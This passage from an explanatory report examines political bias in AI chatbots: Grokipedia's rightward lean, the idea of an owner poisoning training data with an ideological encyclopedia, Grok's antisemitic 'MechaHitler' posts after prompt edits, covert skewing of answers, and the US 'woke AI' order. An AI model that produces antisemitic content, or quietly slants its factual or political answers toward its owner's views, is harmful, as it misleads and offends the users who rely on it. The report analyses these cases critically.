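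Koch and Posztos compared Grokipedia's biographies of US politicians with Wikipedia's. They used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is the difference between the averages of these two probabilities. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The average difference in lean between the two versions was 0.126 for Republicans and almost zero for Democrats.

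For politicians who had served in Congress, the shift in November closely followed their voting records:

$$\text{shift to the right} \approx 0.067 + 0.227x,$$

where $x$ runs from negative for liberals to positive for conservatives. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. But the formula isn't symmetrical. It moves a politician at the exact centre to the right by 0.067, about half the average Republican shift, and only politicians with scores below about −0.30 move left.

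The researchers found no evidence that Republicans were favoured more in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. The classifier can't distinguish an article that sides with a conservative from one that describes his views at length, and the comparison uses Wikipedia as the baseline without showing that Wikipedia is neutral. The study also doesn't measure factual errors, since a biography can favour its subject while containing only true statements.

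Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, warn that governments and companies with enough computing power can now produce large reference works quickly and use them to promote an ideology. An owner could include such a work more than once in a model's training data, as the OLMo developers did with Wikipedia. Other developers' filters might also let it into their training data because it looks like an encyclopedia.

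### Whether mainstream answers are hard to remove

Grok's early history and Gab's results suggest that an owner can't easily remove mainstream answers, because those answers depend on the whole of pretraining. Grok's 2025 prompts moved some answers left and others right, and the version without them resembled other chatbots. *AI's Political Architecture*, which describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Americans who rated models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing on contentious political questions.

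This explanation also fits the antisemitic posts. A prompt makes some kinds of writing more likely, and a model can't always separate the opinions its owner wants from others that often appear alongside them. Some people online who boast of being politically incorrect also praise Hitler. Nobody has shown that this happened inside Grok, but it would explain how an instruction about tone could have such extreme results.

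However, these were mostly crude edits, and the public record exaggerates how often owners fail, because a chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler makes headlines and a slightly weaker answer about vaccines probably doesn't. The 2026 results give more support to the possibility that owners can change a model's answers without people noticing. Grok 4.3 treated liberal and conservative users differently while its average hardly moved, and its default vaccine answers were less firm than its competitors'. Searching led Grok 4.7 to choose Republican candidates whom it did not choose from memory.

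The evidence therefore suggests that prompts are a clumsy way to change a model's general outlook, but that an owner can influence particular answers through training or search without obvious side effects. The evidence is weaker that an owner could reverse a model's answer on settled science. Even Grok 4.3 normally answered that humans cause climate change, and no published test has traced its vaccine answers to a deliberate decision. To test this, researchers would need to ask every release the same factual questions, with and without search and the system prompt, before xAI withdraws it. Timoneda notes that Grok 3 is no longer available for testing.

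### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can also press owners to change their models. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The New Republic reports that the order bars federal agencies from buying models that fail the administration's test for "ideological neutrality". Its stated aim is for models to be truthful, nonpartisan tools. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to include the order's principles in their contracts for language models.

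The order covers federal purchases, so a company could sell a different model to everyone else. But maintaining two versions costs money, so a developer might prefer to change the model for all its customers. The *Washington Post*'s results suggest that any such effect was limited a year later, at least for ChatGPT, although the test has no earlier results for comparison.

There is a reasonable case for neutrality on value questions. A government shouldn't want its staff to rely on a model that gives only one side's arguments about abortion, and Anthropic already has a similar goal for Claude. However, the buyer also decides what counts as neutral. An official who considers the scientific consensus on vaccines or climate change partisan could call an accurate answer biased, and a developer that tried to satisfy him by presenting both sides as equal would make its model less accurate.

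Other political pressure on developers shows why critics worry. In the same month as the order, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In November, Vice President JD Vance called some AI bias "absurd" in response to a post comparing Grok's and ChatGPT's answers when asked whether Trump is a fascist. Both said no, but ChatGPT added that many political scientists see fascistic tendencies in some of his rhetoric and actions.

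These complaints were about judgements of a politician, so they don't show that the order has changed any scientific answer. The government could change such answers more directly in a chatbot it runs itself, like the one on America.gov, because it can choose and edit the sources without asking Google or xAI to retrain a model.
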